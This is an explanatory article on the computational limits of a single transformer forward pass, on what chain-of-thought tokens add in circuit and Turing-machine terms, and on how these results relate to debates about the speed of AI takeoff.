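# Chain of thought and the serial-depth limit of transformers: what the theorems show and whether it matters for AI takeoff

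## Background: how a transformer computes and what takeoff means

Almost all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it computes each token in the same fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question. In the early 2020s, computer scientists began to work out what this limit rules out. They also proved that a transformer can get past the limit if it writes intermediate tokens and reads them back. This is called chain of thought, and AI companies have built their strongest models around it since late 2024. The change has become part of an older debate about takeoff, the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it. Some people expect chain of thought to make takeoff more abrupt, some expect it to make takeoff more gradual, and others doubt that the limit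 ever held models back.

### How a transformer produces a token

A transformer takes as input a string of n tokens, such as the words of a question. In the standard description, which *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives in full, the model first turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. It adds a vector for the token to a vector for the token's position in the string, so the same word gets different vectors in third and seventh place.

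The n vectors then pass through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer takes in n vectors and returns n vectors, in two stages. In the attention stage, the layer scores each position against itself and every earlier position. Later positions are excluded, which is called masking. The layer turns the scores into weights that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. It then takes a weighted average of the information at those positions and adds the result to the current position's vector. In the feedforward stage, a small neural network, the same one at every position, transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to pick the next token. One run through all the layers, from the input to one new token, is called a forward pass.

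The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest sequence of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. In a transformer, each vector depends only on vectors in the layer below, so the hardware can compute a whole layer at once, and a longer prompt doesn't increase the serial depth. For example, a model with 100 layers computes one vector per token in each layer. That makes 1,000 vectors for a prompt of ten tokens and a million for a prompt of 10,000, but the serial depth is 100 layers in both cases.

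Engineers chose this design because it lets training run in parallel. During training, the model predicts words in a text that already exists, and a transformer can make all those predictions at once, so engineers can spread the work over many processors. Quanta Magazine's *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* points out that this advantage disappears once training ends. The words of an answer do not exist yet, so the model has to produce them one by one.

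Producing tokens one at a time, however, lets the model carry out a longer chain of sequential steps than a single pass allows. The model appends each new token to the input and runs again on the longer string. If F(w) is the token that the model produces from a string w, the second pass runs on w followed by F(w), and so on. Within a single pass, information only moves up the stack, so no other layer can use a result that first appears in layer 100. Once the model has written that result as a token, it enters the next pass at the bottom, and all 100 layers can build on it. Each layer in the new pass can also draw on vectors from earlier positions, but only those from the layer directly below it, so the written token is the only route from the top of the stack back to the bottom. Fifty tokens of working allow a chain of up to 5,000 layers, compared with 100 in a single pass. *The Serial Scaling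 Hypothesis*, by Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, draws the same contrast between the next token, which is always a computation of fixed depth, and a whole sentence, which is not.

### A serial task: multiplying shuffles

Extra depth is useful only if some tasks need it. Liu and colleagues use balls in a box to illustrate the difference between tasks that need it and tasks that don't. A formula can predict the path of a single ball bouncing off the walls, so calculating its position after ten seconds takes about as much work as after one. With five balls, each collision depends on the earlier ones, and nobody knows a way to calculate the later positions without working through the collisions in order.

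Theorists prefer a tidier example, the permutation word problem. A permutation is a reordering of a fixed set of objects, in other words a shuffle. The task is to take a list of n shuffles and find the single shuffle that has the same effect as carrying them all out in order, which mathematicians call their product. (In the yes-or-no version, the task is to say whether the list brings the objects back to their starting order.) Below are three shuffles of five objects, with the running product after each step:

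| Step | Shuffle | Row afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | A B C D E |
| 1 | Swap the first two objects | B A C D E |
| 2 | Move the first object to the end | A C D E B |
| 3 | Swap the second and fifth objects | A B D E C |

The three shuffles together have the same effect as a single shuffle that leaves the first two objects in place and moves the third to the end. The order of the steps matters. Doing step 2 before step 1 gives C B D E A after two steps, instead of the A C D E B shown in the table.

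The right-hand column shows a chain of thought for this problem. Each step is easy to write because the model needs only the latest row and the next shuffle, and five objects have just 120 possible orders. If the model must answer immediately, it has to work out the final row from the list of shuffles in a single pass.

The machine doesn't have to go through the list one shuffle at a time, though. The shuffles must stay in order but can be grouped in any way, so the machine can multiply neighbouring pairs simultaneously, then multiply neighbouring pairs of the results, and continue until one shuffle remains. A thousand shuffles take ten rounds this way, which might well fit inside 100 layers. The theory is about what happens as the list grows, not about lists of a thousand. The number of rounds rises slowly but without limit as the list gets longer, while the number of layers stays fixed.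 Whether a cleverer method could use a constant number of rounds is a question about circuits.

### Circuits and complexity classes

A circuit is a network of gates, wired without loops, that turns a string of zeros and ones into an output. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth, which corresponds to serial depth, is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so complexity theorists study families of circuits, one for each input length n (with a simple procedure for generating them), and ask how size and depth grow with n. A family has polynomial size if the number of gates stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

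A complexity class collects the problems that are solvable within given limits. Five of them bear on transformers:

| Class | What it allows | Example of a problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates; AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs | Adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1 | Deciding which of two candidates won a vote |
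| NC1 | Circuits of two-input gates whose depth grows with the logarithm of n | The permutation word problem for five objects |
| L | An ordinary computer whose working memory grows with the logarithm of n, enough for a few counters | Following one-way arrows, one out of each place, to see whether the trail reaches a goal |
| P | An ordinary computer that takes a polynomial number of steps | Working out the output of a given circuit, gate by gate |

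Majority gates matter because attention averages over every position in the input. A circuit of two-input gates needs more depth to average more numbers, but a circuit with majority gates can do it in constant depth. This is roughly why theorems place a single forward pass inside TC0.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. TC0 is known to be strictly larger than AC0, because no AC0 circuit family can compute a majority. From TC0 to P, no one has proved that any class is strictly larger than the one before it, though almost all theorists expect NC1 to be larger than TC0 and P to be larger than L. Kolaitis and Sengupta list even whether TC0 equals P as an unsolved question. A proof that TC0 is smaller than NC1 would settle it, because P contains NC1.

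The permutation word problem for five objects is among the hardest problems in NC1, so a TC0 method for it would yield one for every other problem in the class. The claim that one pass cannot multiply arbitrarily long lists of shuffles is therefore exactly as certain as the belief that TC0 and NC1 differ. Liu and colleagues go too far in describing colliding bodies and several other problems as proven to lie outside TC0, because, as they acknowledge, the division between serial and parallel problems rests on a conjecture.

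Decades of failed attempts to find parallel methods support the conjecture, but the lack of a known parallel method is weak evidence that any particular problem is serial. In bipartite matching, for example, the task is to pair off n men and n women given a list of who is willing to date whom. Textbooks have long taught a polynomial-time method. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in June 2026 five researchers found a fast parallel method that works without relying on random choices. With polynomially many processors, it takes time polynomial in the logarithm of n. Parallel methods that rely on random choices had existed since the 1980s, which made the result less surprising, but it settled a question that had been open for about as long.

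AI systems have begun to settle old questions in complexity theory, so the list of open ones has become less stable. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the conjecture that P differs from NP (the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow judges that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). His *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists dozens of earlier results by an OpenAI model, including a proof that random choices add nothing to the power of L. None of them separates TC0 from NC1, L or P.

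Experts disagree about how soon such separations will come. Fortnow argues in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that showing a problem is hard requires ruling out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights. He does not expect to see P ≠ NP proved in his lifetime. Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), now feels that such a proof "is not far". Even if he is right, P ≠ NP would not by itself separate TC0 from NC1.

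### From scratchpads to reasoning models

The practice of writing out steps came before most of the theory. In 2021 Maxwell Nye and colleagues at Google trained language models to write intermediate results into a "scratchpad" before answering, using worked examples of tasks such as long addition and running short programs. In 2022 another Google team got a similar effect without further training by putting worked solutions into the prompt. Large models then produced their own steps and solved problems that had seemed too hard for them. This method, called chain-of-thought prompting, spread quickly while researchers were still struggling to explain why it worked, according to Quanta Magazine. In 2019 Pablo Barceló and two other researchers had already proved that an idealized transformer that feeds its output back in as input can be as powerful as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical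 model of a general-purpose computer. Their proof relied on unrealistic assumptions, and theorems about intermediate tokens under more realistic assumptions followed in 2023.

Reasoning models began with OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024. Developers train these models to write long chains of thought, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. Scratchpad models learn to imitate written-out steps, but developers reward a reasoning model for its final answer, so its chain of thought can take any form that helps and may run to many thousands of tokens.

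The theorems are about expressivity, meaning what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training ever finds that setting. A proof that transformers with a chain of thought can solve a problem does not show that any actual model will learn to solve it. The negative results are limited too. As the computer scientist Daniel Hsu explained to Quanta Magazine, they rule out a perfect solution for all cases, but a model might still do well on the cases that come up.

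### What takeoff means

A takeoff is abrupt if AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in a single jump or over days to months, and gradual if this takes years. Much of the literature uses "fast" and "slow" instead, which has caused a lot of confusion because writers use those words for two different things.

One measure of takeoff speed is calendar time. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. The other measure is smoothness, meaning whether progress continues a trend that observers could have projected or departs from it. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test closer to this second measure. He defines takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year,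 so that the fastest growth follows growth that is already exceptionally fast.

A takeoff can be abrupt even if progress is continuous. If the abilities of AI systems doubled every week for twenty weeks, they would grow smoothly, but about a millionfold in under five months, and governments and companies would have only those months to respond. Christiano expected a slow takeoff to have large effects sooner than a fast one, because AI systems would already be speeding up research and the economy before they reached human level.

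## What a single pass through a transformer cannot compute

Arguments that link chain of thought to takeoff start from a theorem about a single forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that TC0 circuits can compute anything a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes in one pass, as long as the numbers inside the transformer have O(log n) bits, which means at most a constant multiple of log n, where n is the number of input tokens.

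### How the proof works

The proof converts the transformer into a circuit, one layer at a time. Most of a layer's operations involve only a few vectors at once, and the circuit can compute these with lookup tables. A function of c log n bits has 2^(c log n) = n^c possible inputs, so its table has polynomially many rows. The circuit has one AND gate per row, which outputs 1 when the input matches that row. For each output bit, an OR gate combines the AND gates for the rows in which that bit should be 1. The depth is three, including the NOT gates that negate inputs, however complicated the function is.

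A lookup table is no use for a sum over the whole input, because n numbers of log n bits each have far too many possible values. Here the circuit needs majority gates, which can add n such numbers in some constant depth s. One layer then takes five stages:

| Stage | What each result depends on | Circuit depth |
|---|---|---|
| Score every pair of positions (including the exponential) | Two vectors | 3 |
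| Add up the scores for each position | Up to n numbers | s |
| Divide each score by the total and multiply by the vector | A score, a total and a vector | 3 |
| Add up the weighted vectors | Up to n vectors | s |
| Apply the feedforward network | The vectors at one position | 3 |

That makes 9 + 2s for each layer. Turning the tokens into their first vectors takes another 3, so a transformer with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d. This formula does not include the input length n, so a longer prompt makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

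Nobody could build this circuit for a real model. A vector of 10,000 16-bit numbers has 160,000 bits, so a lookup table for a single vector would need 2^160,000 rows. The construction is useful only for showing how depth scales with input length.

TC0 includes substantial computations, such as multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that can evaluate any TC0 circuit if the prompt contains a description of it. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, later work showed that transformers can compute everything in TC0 if the size of their vectors can grow polynomially with the input's length, so the theorem's upper limit is essentially tight.

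### What the assumptions do

The limit on precision prevents a transformer from packing a long computation into a single number. With unlimited digits, one number could encode the entire input, and the early proof that transformers are as powerful as Turing machines relied on this kind of assumption. Recording a position in an input of length n takes about log n bits, so a vector with O(log n) bits can point to a few other positions but cannot store the whole input.

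Real hardware is more restrictive, since it uses 16 or 32 bits for each number whatever the length of the prompt. If precision stays constant while n grows, rounding limits a single pass to the smaller class AC0. In the standard 16-bit floating-point format, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048, so a running count of ones stops at 2,048. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) uses a general version of this fact. If the machine adds numbers from smallest to largest, every format has a cap k beyond which further copies of the same number don't change the sum. A circuit can check whether at least k inputs have a given value without majority gates, by testing every group of k positions, of which there are at most n^k. Majority gates were needed only for the sums, so AND, OR and NOT gates are now enough. In the paper's models, which have no information about word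 order, a transformer can recognise texts with exactly five copies of a token, but not texts that contain more of one token than of another.

Logarithmic precision nevertheless describes models in use better. In the 32-bit format, a running count stops increasing only at about 17 million, which is more than the number of tokens in almost any prompt. The choice of precision doesn't affect the upper limit, because TC0 contains AC0.

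The theorem also guarantees uniformity, meaning that one simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. Without this condition, a circuit family could have the answers built in. For example, the circuit for length n could be a single gate that outputs 1 if the nth computer program eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. No algorithm can decide this for every program, yet this family does, so a class that includes such families does not measure what machines can do. Earlier limits on transformers lacked uniformity. Merrill and Sabharwal established it by showing that a machine with O(log n) bits of memory can print the whole circuit for any given n.

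### Long lists of shuffles

If some transformer could multiply lists of shuffles of every length in a single pass, then by the theorem there would be a family of TC0 circuits for the permutation word problem, and TC0 would equal NC1. The same would follow if the transformer failed at only finitely many lengths, because the circuits could store the answers for those lengths. So unless the two classes are equal, every fixed transformer fails at infinitely many lengths.

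With four objects or fewer, TC0 circuits can multiply a list of shuffles of any length, because the problem reduces to a few rounds of counting. This reduction first fails at five objects. Mathematicians call the groups of shuffles for which it fails non-solvable, and *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) lists products in such groups among the natural candidates for a problem that separates constant from logarithmic depth.

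A theorem about perfect solutions might seem to leave room for a transformer that gets nearly every list right. For shuffles it doesn't, because of a standard trick for disguising one list as another. Take a list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ and pick random shuffles r₁, …, rₙ. Write r⁻¹ for the shuffle that undoes r, and replace the list with

g₁r₁, r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, r₂⁻¹g₃r₃, …, rₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙrₙ.

When the machine multiplies these, r₁⁻¹ cancels the r₁ before it, r₂⁻¹ cancels r₂, and so on, leaving the original product followed by rₙ, which is easy to undo. The new list is completely random, whatever the original was. A transformer that is right on 60% of random lists would therefore be right on 60% of the disguised versions of any particular list. A circuit could try many disguised versions in parallel and take the most common answer in constant depth. That would put the whole problem in a version of TC0 that allows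 random choices.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts the limit lower still. It considers the 60 shuffles of five objects that consist of an even number of swaps. Citing a 2013 result by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, it concludes that on long enough random lists of these shuffles, the best accuracy any shallow circuit can reach is about 1 in 60, no better than guessing. For TC0 circuits this can be true only if TC0 and NC1 differ, since otherwise some TC0 circuit would get every list right.

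### Limits that need no conjecture

Some limits on transformers are unconditional, but they apply to restricted models, to narrow ones or to extremely hard problems.

The oldest results concern hard attention, in which each attention step copies information from the single highest-scoring position instead of taking a weighted average. Michael Hahn proved in 2020 that transformers of this kind cannot decide whether a long string of zeros and ones has an even number of ones, a task called parity. Later work placed them inside the circuit class AC0. Mathematicians have proved that AC0 contains neither parity nor majority, so these limits don't depend on an unproven conjecture. But language models in use take weighted averages, so Hahn's proof doesn't cover them directly.

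The same proofs about AC0 do apply to ordinary attention if precision is constant. Parity is a special case of the permutation word problem. If each 1 means "swap the first two objects" and each 0 means "do nothing", the objects return to their starting order exactly when the number of ones is even. A transformer with constant precision therefore provably cannot solve the permutation word problem at every length. The conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ is needed only when precision may grow with the input. But the constant-precision proof depends on rounding, so it has little bearing on inputs short enough for 32 bits to count every token.

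In 2024, Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved the first unconditional limit for ordinary transformers with several layers. The task they studied is applying a series of functions, each given as a table in the prompt. Finding the landlord of the doctor of Anna's boss is an example. They proved that a transformer with L layers needs a width of at least n^(2^(−4L)) to compose L functions, where n is the number of tokens in the prompt. Width here means the length of the transformer's vectors times the number of attention heads times the bits of precision. A transformer with one more layer can do the task with a far smaller width.

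This bound is too small to matter for real models. With two layers and a million tokens, it comes to a width of about 1.06, which any transformer exceeds. It also leaves open whether there is a single task that no fixed transformer can do, because enough layers can handle any given number of functions. The conditional theorem is about such a task. The method relies on masking, which lets information flow only from earlier positions to later ones. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that a similar result for transformers without masking would imply new limits on constant-depth circuits, which would itself be a breakthrough.

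No fixed transformer of logarithmic precision can compute the permanent of a matrix (the formula for the determinant with all the minus signs changed to plus) in a single pass. This follows from two results and doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal mention that Eric Allender proved in 1999 that the permanent lies outside TC0 under a stricter form of uniformity, and David Chiang and others later showed that transformers meet this stricter condition. These results tell us little about what chain of thought adds, though, because complexity theorists expect the permanent to lie far outside P, which would put it beyond the reach of any chain of practical length.

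### Did the proofs of 2026 settle the question?

The limits of a single pass depend partly on two open questions. One is whether TC0 equals NC1, which decides whether a single pass can handle shuffles. The other is whether NC equals P, where NC is the class of problems solvable by circuits of polynomial size whose depth is at most some fixed power of log n. If NC is smaller than P, some problems in P are out of reach even for transformers whose depth grows slowly with input length. Proving either pair unequal would also show that TC0 differs from P, a question Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed as open in August 2026.

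The November 2026 proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not settle either question. These classes concern algebraic circuits, whose gates add and multiply numbers. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the Anthropic proof shows such a circuit must have size at least roughly 2^((log n)^(4/3)) to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix. The OpenAI proof gives a slightly weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, but both bounds grow faster than any polynomial in n.

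Unlike algebraic circuits, ordinary circuits can inspect the individual bits of a number, so a task that is hard for algebraic circuits may be easy for ordinary ones. Lance Fortnow explains on the blog Computational Complexity that the counterpart of VP ≠ VNP for ordinary circuits would be that no circuits of polynomial size and depth around (log n)² can compute the permanent. VP ≠ VNP does not imply this, and proving it would still leave NC versus P open, because the permanent is probably not in P.

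The lower bounds proved directly for ordinary circuits are still modest. Separating TC0 from NC1 requires showing that some problem in NC1 needs more than polynomial size at every constant depth. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds for SYM◦THR and THR◦THR* (Nag, 2026) proves that a very hard problem needs nearly n³ wires in circuits with two levels of threshold gates, which are close relatives of majority gates. For circuits of unrestricted depth, *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an OpenAI model has proved that deciding whether all the items in a list are different takes size at least n times a power of log n. Earlier bounds for problems of this kind were linear.

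A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ may be closer than these figures suggest. Threshold circuits of depth d are known to need about n^(1 + 2.41^(−d)) wires to compute parity. In 2019 Lijie Chen and Roei Tell proved that TC0 and NC1 differ if, for every constant c above 1, such circuits need about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires for a problem such as multiplying shuffles.

The conjecture could also be false. Aaronson mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many theorists had relied on and which holds that certain satisfiability puzzles take time exponential in their size. This lowered his confidence that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%, and he raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. If TC0 equaled NC1, constant-depth circuits for long lists of shuffles would exist, but they might still be far too large, or need far too many layers, for any transformer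 to use.

### How severe the limit is at real sizes

Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that their negative results apply only when n is large enough, and that a transformer might easily solve the same problems for small n. For shuffles, even a long list can count as small. Multiplying 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes only ten levels, and each doubling of the list adds one more. Even if every level took four transformer layers, 100 layers would be enough for 25 levels, which can multiply about 33 million shuffles.

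*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies transformers whose number of layers grows in proportion to log n. These transformers can solve two kinds of problem that transformers of fixed depth cannot, if the standard conjectures hold. They can track any process with a fixed number of possible states, such as the changing order of five objects, and they can decide whether a path connects two points in a network. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing transformers with clusters of computers that work in rounds, computing separately and then exchanging messages. A constant number of attention layers can simulate a constant number of rounds, and vice versa, so methods designed for clusters also apply to transformers.

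Pairing works for shuffles because a combined shuffle takes no more space to describe than a single one. More generally, a machine can summarise any stretch of a process in a table with one row for each possible starting state, showing the state the process ends in. It can then merge the tables of neighbouring stretches. The table has 120 rows for five objects, about a million for a program with 20 bits of memory, and more than the number of atoms in the observable universe for a program with 300 bits. Pairing therefore helps only when very little information passes from each step to the next.

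This is why the limit is more serious for P-complete problems, the hardest in P. A parallel shortcut for one of them would give a shortcut for all of P, so NC would equal P. One example from Merrill and Sabharwal's list is Horn satisfiability, which amounts to working out what follows from a set of if–then rules. If each rule has only one condition, the task is to follow arrows from fact to fact, and a machine can repeatedly double the distance it covers. But no such method is known if a rule can require several facts at once ("if A and B, then C"). A prompt may contain a thousand rules, each of which needs the conclusion of the rule before it and other facts derived along the way. The obvious method then takes a thousand rounds, and 100 layers may not be enough. Many sets of rules have much shorter chains, which a single pass could handle.

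Developers can also add layers from one model to the next. In a discussion at Computational Complexity (2025), one commenter pointed out that the big laboratories have stopped publishing their exact layer counts. Another had the impression that recent networks are becoming wider and shallower because these train more efficiently in parallel, though "shallow" here still means hundreds of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits, which they call the parallelism tradeoff. They also suggest, without evidence, that shallowness may help by narrowing the range of functions that training has to search.

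So for shuffles and other processes with few states, the limit matters only for prompts much longer than those models receive today, but a few hundred dependent steps may exceed it when a computation carries a lot of information from step to step.

### Filler tokens add width, not depth

Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman tested whether extra tokens can help a transformer even when they carry no information. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), they trained small transformers on puzzles such as finding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. Models that produced a row of dots before answering solved puzzles that models without the dots could not. The models learned to use the dots only with specially designed training examples.

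The dots help because each one adds a vector in every layer, which the model can use to check more groups of three items at the same time. A list of 100 items contains 161,700 such groups, and the vectors for 100 positions may not have room for all the checks. The checks don't depend on one another, so they don't need extra depth.

Adding a thousand dots to the prompt of a 100-layer model adds 100,000 vectors, but the serial depth is still 100 layers, as it is for any longer prompt. The proof of the TC0 theorem leads to the same conclusion. If n² dots are added to a prompt of n tokens, its length is still polynomial in n and the logarithm of its length only about doubles, so the circuit gets bigger but its depth remains 3 + (9 + 2s)d. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved, in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), that a polynomial number of blank tokens gives a standard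 idealised transformer exactly the power of TC0. Blank tokens can therefore bring a transformer of fixed width up to the limit for a single pass, but not past it.

Pause tokens are a trained version of the same idea. In *Think Before You Speak* (2023), Sachin Goyal and colleagues trained and ran a one-billion-parameter language model with a special token repeated several times in its input. The model improved on eight of nine tasks, including gains of 18 percentage points on a test of finding answers in a passage and 1 point on mathematical word problems. The difference fits the theory, since searching a passage is parallel work and multi-step arithmetic is more serial, but two benchmarks are weak evidence.

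He and colleagues prove a more general result. Suppose someone replaces a model's chain of thought with text that depends only on the question and that a shallow circuit could produce, such as dots or the question repeated. The model's accuracy then cannot exceed the best that a shallow circuit can achieve on the task, however the model was trained. The hardware can process such text all at once, because none of it depends on the result of an earlier pass.

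## What written intermediate steps add

Unlike filler tokens, a chain of thought carries results from one pass to the next. From 2023 onwards, theorists worked out how much a model gains from this and how many tokens each gain requires.

### One gate per token

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer with a constant number of layers and constant precision can simulate any circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens. They order the gates so that each one comes after any gates whose outputs it uses. The model then writes each gate's value in that order, as a 0 or a 1.

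The wiring of the circuit sits in the position vectors. The vector at each position holds the type of the next gate and the numbers of the inputs or gates that feed it. In each pass, attention fetches those values, the feedforward network applies AND, OR or NOT, and the model writes the result. Take a circuit with two inputs and two gates that computes "input 2 and not input 1". If the inputs are 0 and 1, the model needs two passes:

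| Pass | Instruction in the position vector | Values fetched | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gate 3 is NOT of input 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Gate 4 is AND of input 2 and gate 3 | 1, 1 | 1 |

A circuit a thousand gates deep needs no more layers than this one, because every written value enters the next pass at the bottom layer. But the vectors must get longer as the circuit grows, in proportion to log n, to fit the gate numbers.

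The construction is awkward because its position vectors contain the whole circuit. A new input length needs a new set of vectors, and the "program" stored in them is at least as long as the computation itself. The result is therefore non-uniform, in the sense used earlier for circuits. With polynomially many tokens, Li and colleagues' transformers capture P/poly, the class of everything that polynomial-size circuits can compute, however those circuits are obtained. This class is larger than P.

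### One Turing-machine move per token

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, avoid this problem by simulating a Turing machine instead of a circuit. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell, and a fixed number of internal states. On each move it reads the symbol under the head and looks up in a fixed table which symbol to write, which state to enter and which way to move. The same table works for inputs of every length, so a single transformer can simulate the machine on all of them.

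Each token in the chain records the symbol written, the new state and the direction the head moved in one step of the machine. The chain doesn't contain a copy of the tape, so the next pass has to work out which symbol is under the head. It adds up the moves so far to find which cell the head is over, finds the latest token that records a write to that cell, and copies the symbol from it. Suppose the machine starts at cell 1, writes X and moves right, writes Y and moves right, then writes Z and moves left. The moves add up to one cell to the right, so the head is over cell 2. The second token records the latest write to that cell, so the symbol is Y. The feedforward network then applies the machine's table to Y and the current state, and the model writes the fourth token.

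The difficult part is matching cells, because attention computes averages and not sums. A total movement of 3 comes out as 0.3 after 10 tokens and as 0.15 after 20, so the same cell looks different at different times. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard component of transformers that rescales a vector to a fixed length. From a position h and a token count i, the model forms the vector

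(h/i, 1/i, −h/i, −1/i).

Changing i changes only the length of this vector, so after rescaling to length one, the vector depends only on h. The dot product of two such rescaled vectors is 1 if they stand for the same cell and less than 1 otherwise. Attention scores are dot products, so the matching tokens get the highest scores, and an extra term breaks ties in favour of the latest one.

The proof needs logarithmic precision and a transformer that differs from the standard design. Attention must average equally over the top-scoring positions and ignore the rest, masking must hide the current position as well as later ones, and the model must be able to normalise a chosen part of a vector instead of the whole.

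Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, study transformers closer to the models in use. Their construction uses the ordinary exponential weights and still works when rounded to bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, for contexts of up to about 10^38 tokens. Earlier constructions can fail at short lengths even with 32 bits. In exchange, the number of layers and the length of the vectors must grow with the logarithm of the number of moves, so doubling the number of moves requires a few more layers.

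### Multiplying shuffles with a chain

The permutation word problem needs a simpler construction because the model has no tape to reconstruct. After reading a list of n shuffles, the model writes the order of the objects after each shuffle, then one more token for the answer.

Each pass starts with the latest row, which is the latest token. To find the next shuffle, the model counts the tokens it has written and uses the same normalisation trick to fetch the shuffle at the matching place in the list. In the three-shuffle example from earlier, the latest row is A C D E B and the third shuffle swaps the second and fifth objects. The feedforward network looks up this combination of row and shuffle among the 120 × 120 = 14,400 possibilities, and the model writes A B D E C. Because each pass applies only one shuffle, the same few layers can handle a list of any length.

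Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on this task. Models that had to answer at once were right about 20% of the time in most settings, the same as guessing one of five numbers. Models trained to write the partial products solved the task well, even with few layers. To test whether the extra information that written steps provide during training explained the difference, the researchers trained a third group to predict the same partial products at the corresponding places in the list, without feeding the predictions back in. These models did worse than those that wrote the steps, especially when they had few layers, so the feedback itself helps.

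### How power grows with the length of the chain

Merrill and Sabharwal's main result compares chains with Turing machines. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in t(n) moves, a transformer can solve it with about t(n) tokens of working. In the other direction, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes t(n) tokens in roughly t(n)² + n² moves. The square appears because the transformer makes n + t(n) passes over the input and the chain, counting one for each token, and each of them may consult every earlier token. These two bounds give most of the following table:

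| Tokens written for an input of length n | What transformers can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A multiple of log n | Nothing outside L | No example is known where these tokens help |
| A multiple of n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one reading of the input (the regular languages) | Multiplying shuffles |
| A multiple of n² | Everything a Turing machine can solve in about n² moves | Deciding whether one-way arrows lead from one point to another |
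| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P | Working out what follows from a set of if–then rules |
| No limit | Everything any computer can solve | Running an arbitrary program that eventually stops |

Li and colleagues tightened the first row by showing that logarithmically many tokens leave a transformer of logarithmic precision inside TC0, where it was without them. A chain of 20 zeros and ones has about a million possible versions. A circuit can test all of them at once by checking whether each token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Exactly one version passes, and the circuit outputs its answer. When the chain has c log n tokens, the number of versions is polynomial in n, so the circuit has polynomial size and constant depth.

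With linearly many tokens, a transformer can solve anything a Turing machine can solve in linear time, which goes beyond following a process with a few states. It cannot solve anything that takes much more than quadratic time or more than linear memory. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that linear chains therefore cannot parse every context-free language (one defined by the kind of grammar that describes nested brackets and most programming languages) unless there is a parsing method that takes roughly quadratic time, and the best known methods are somewhat slower.

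The result in the row for polynomial chains was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. With a chain of polynomial length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, so it cannot solve the hardest problems in NP unless P equals NP.

Jorge Pérez and two colleagues published the early Turing-machine proof behind the last row in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019), with a fuller version in 2021. Their transformer has a fixed number of neurons and no external memory, but its values can have any number of digits and it can take any number of steps. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, a 2026 proof extends the result to softmax attention, the kind used in practice, with precision that grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. However, Brösamle and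 Eckstein note that the chain in this proof can be exponentially longer than the run of the Turing machine it simulates.

### Arithmetic and dynamic programming

*Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies chains that resemble the working people write, unlike the chains in these constructions. Its two tasks are evaluating an expression such as (7 × 5) + (6 − 4) and solving a set of linear equations. All arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime, which keeps the numbers from growing. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width can give the answers directly for all input lengths. With written steps, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations. In the arithmetic chain, the model carries out one operation per line and copies down the rest. For the equations, it eliminates one variable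 at a time.

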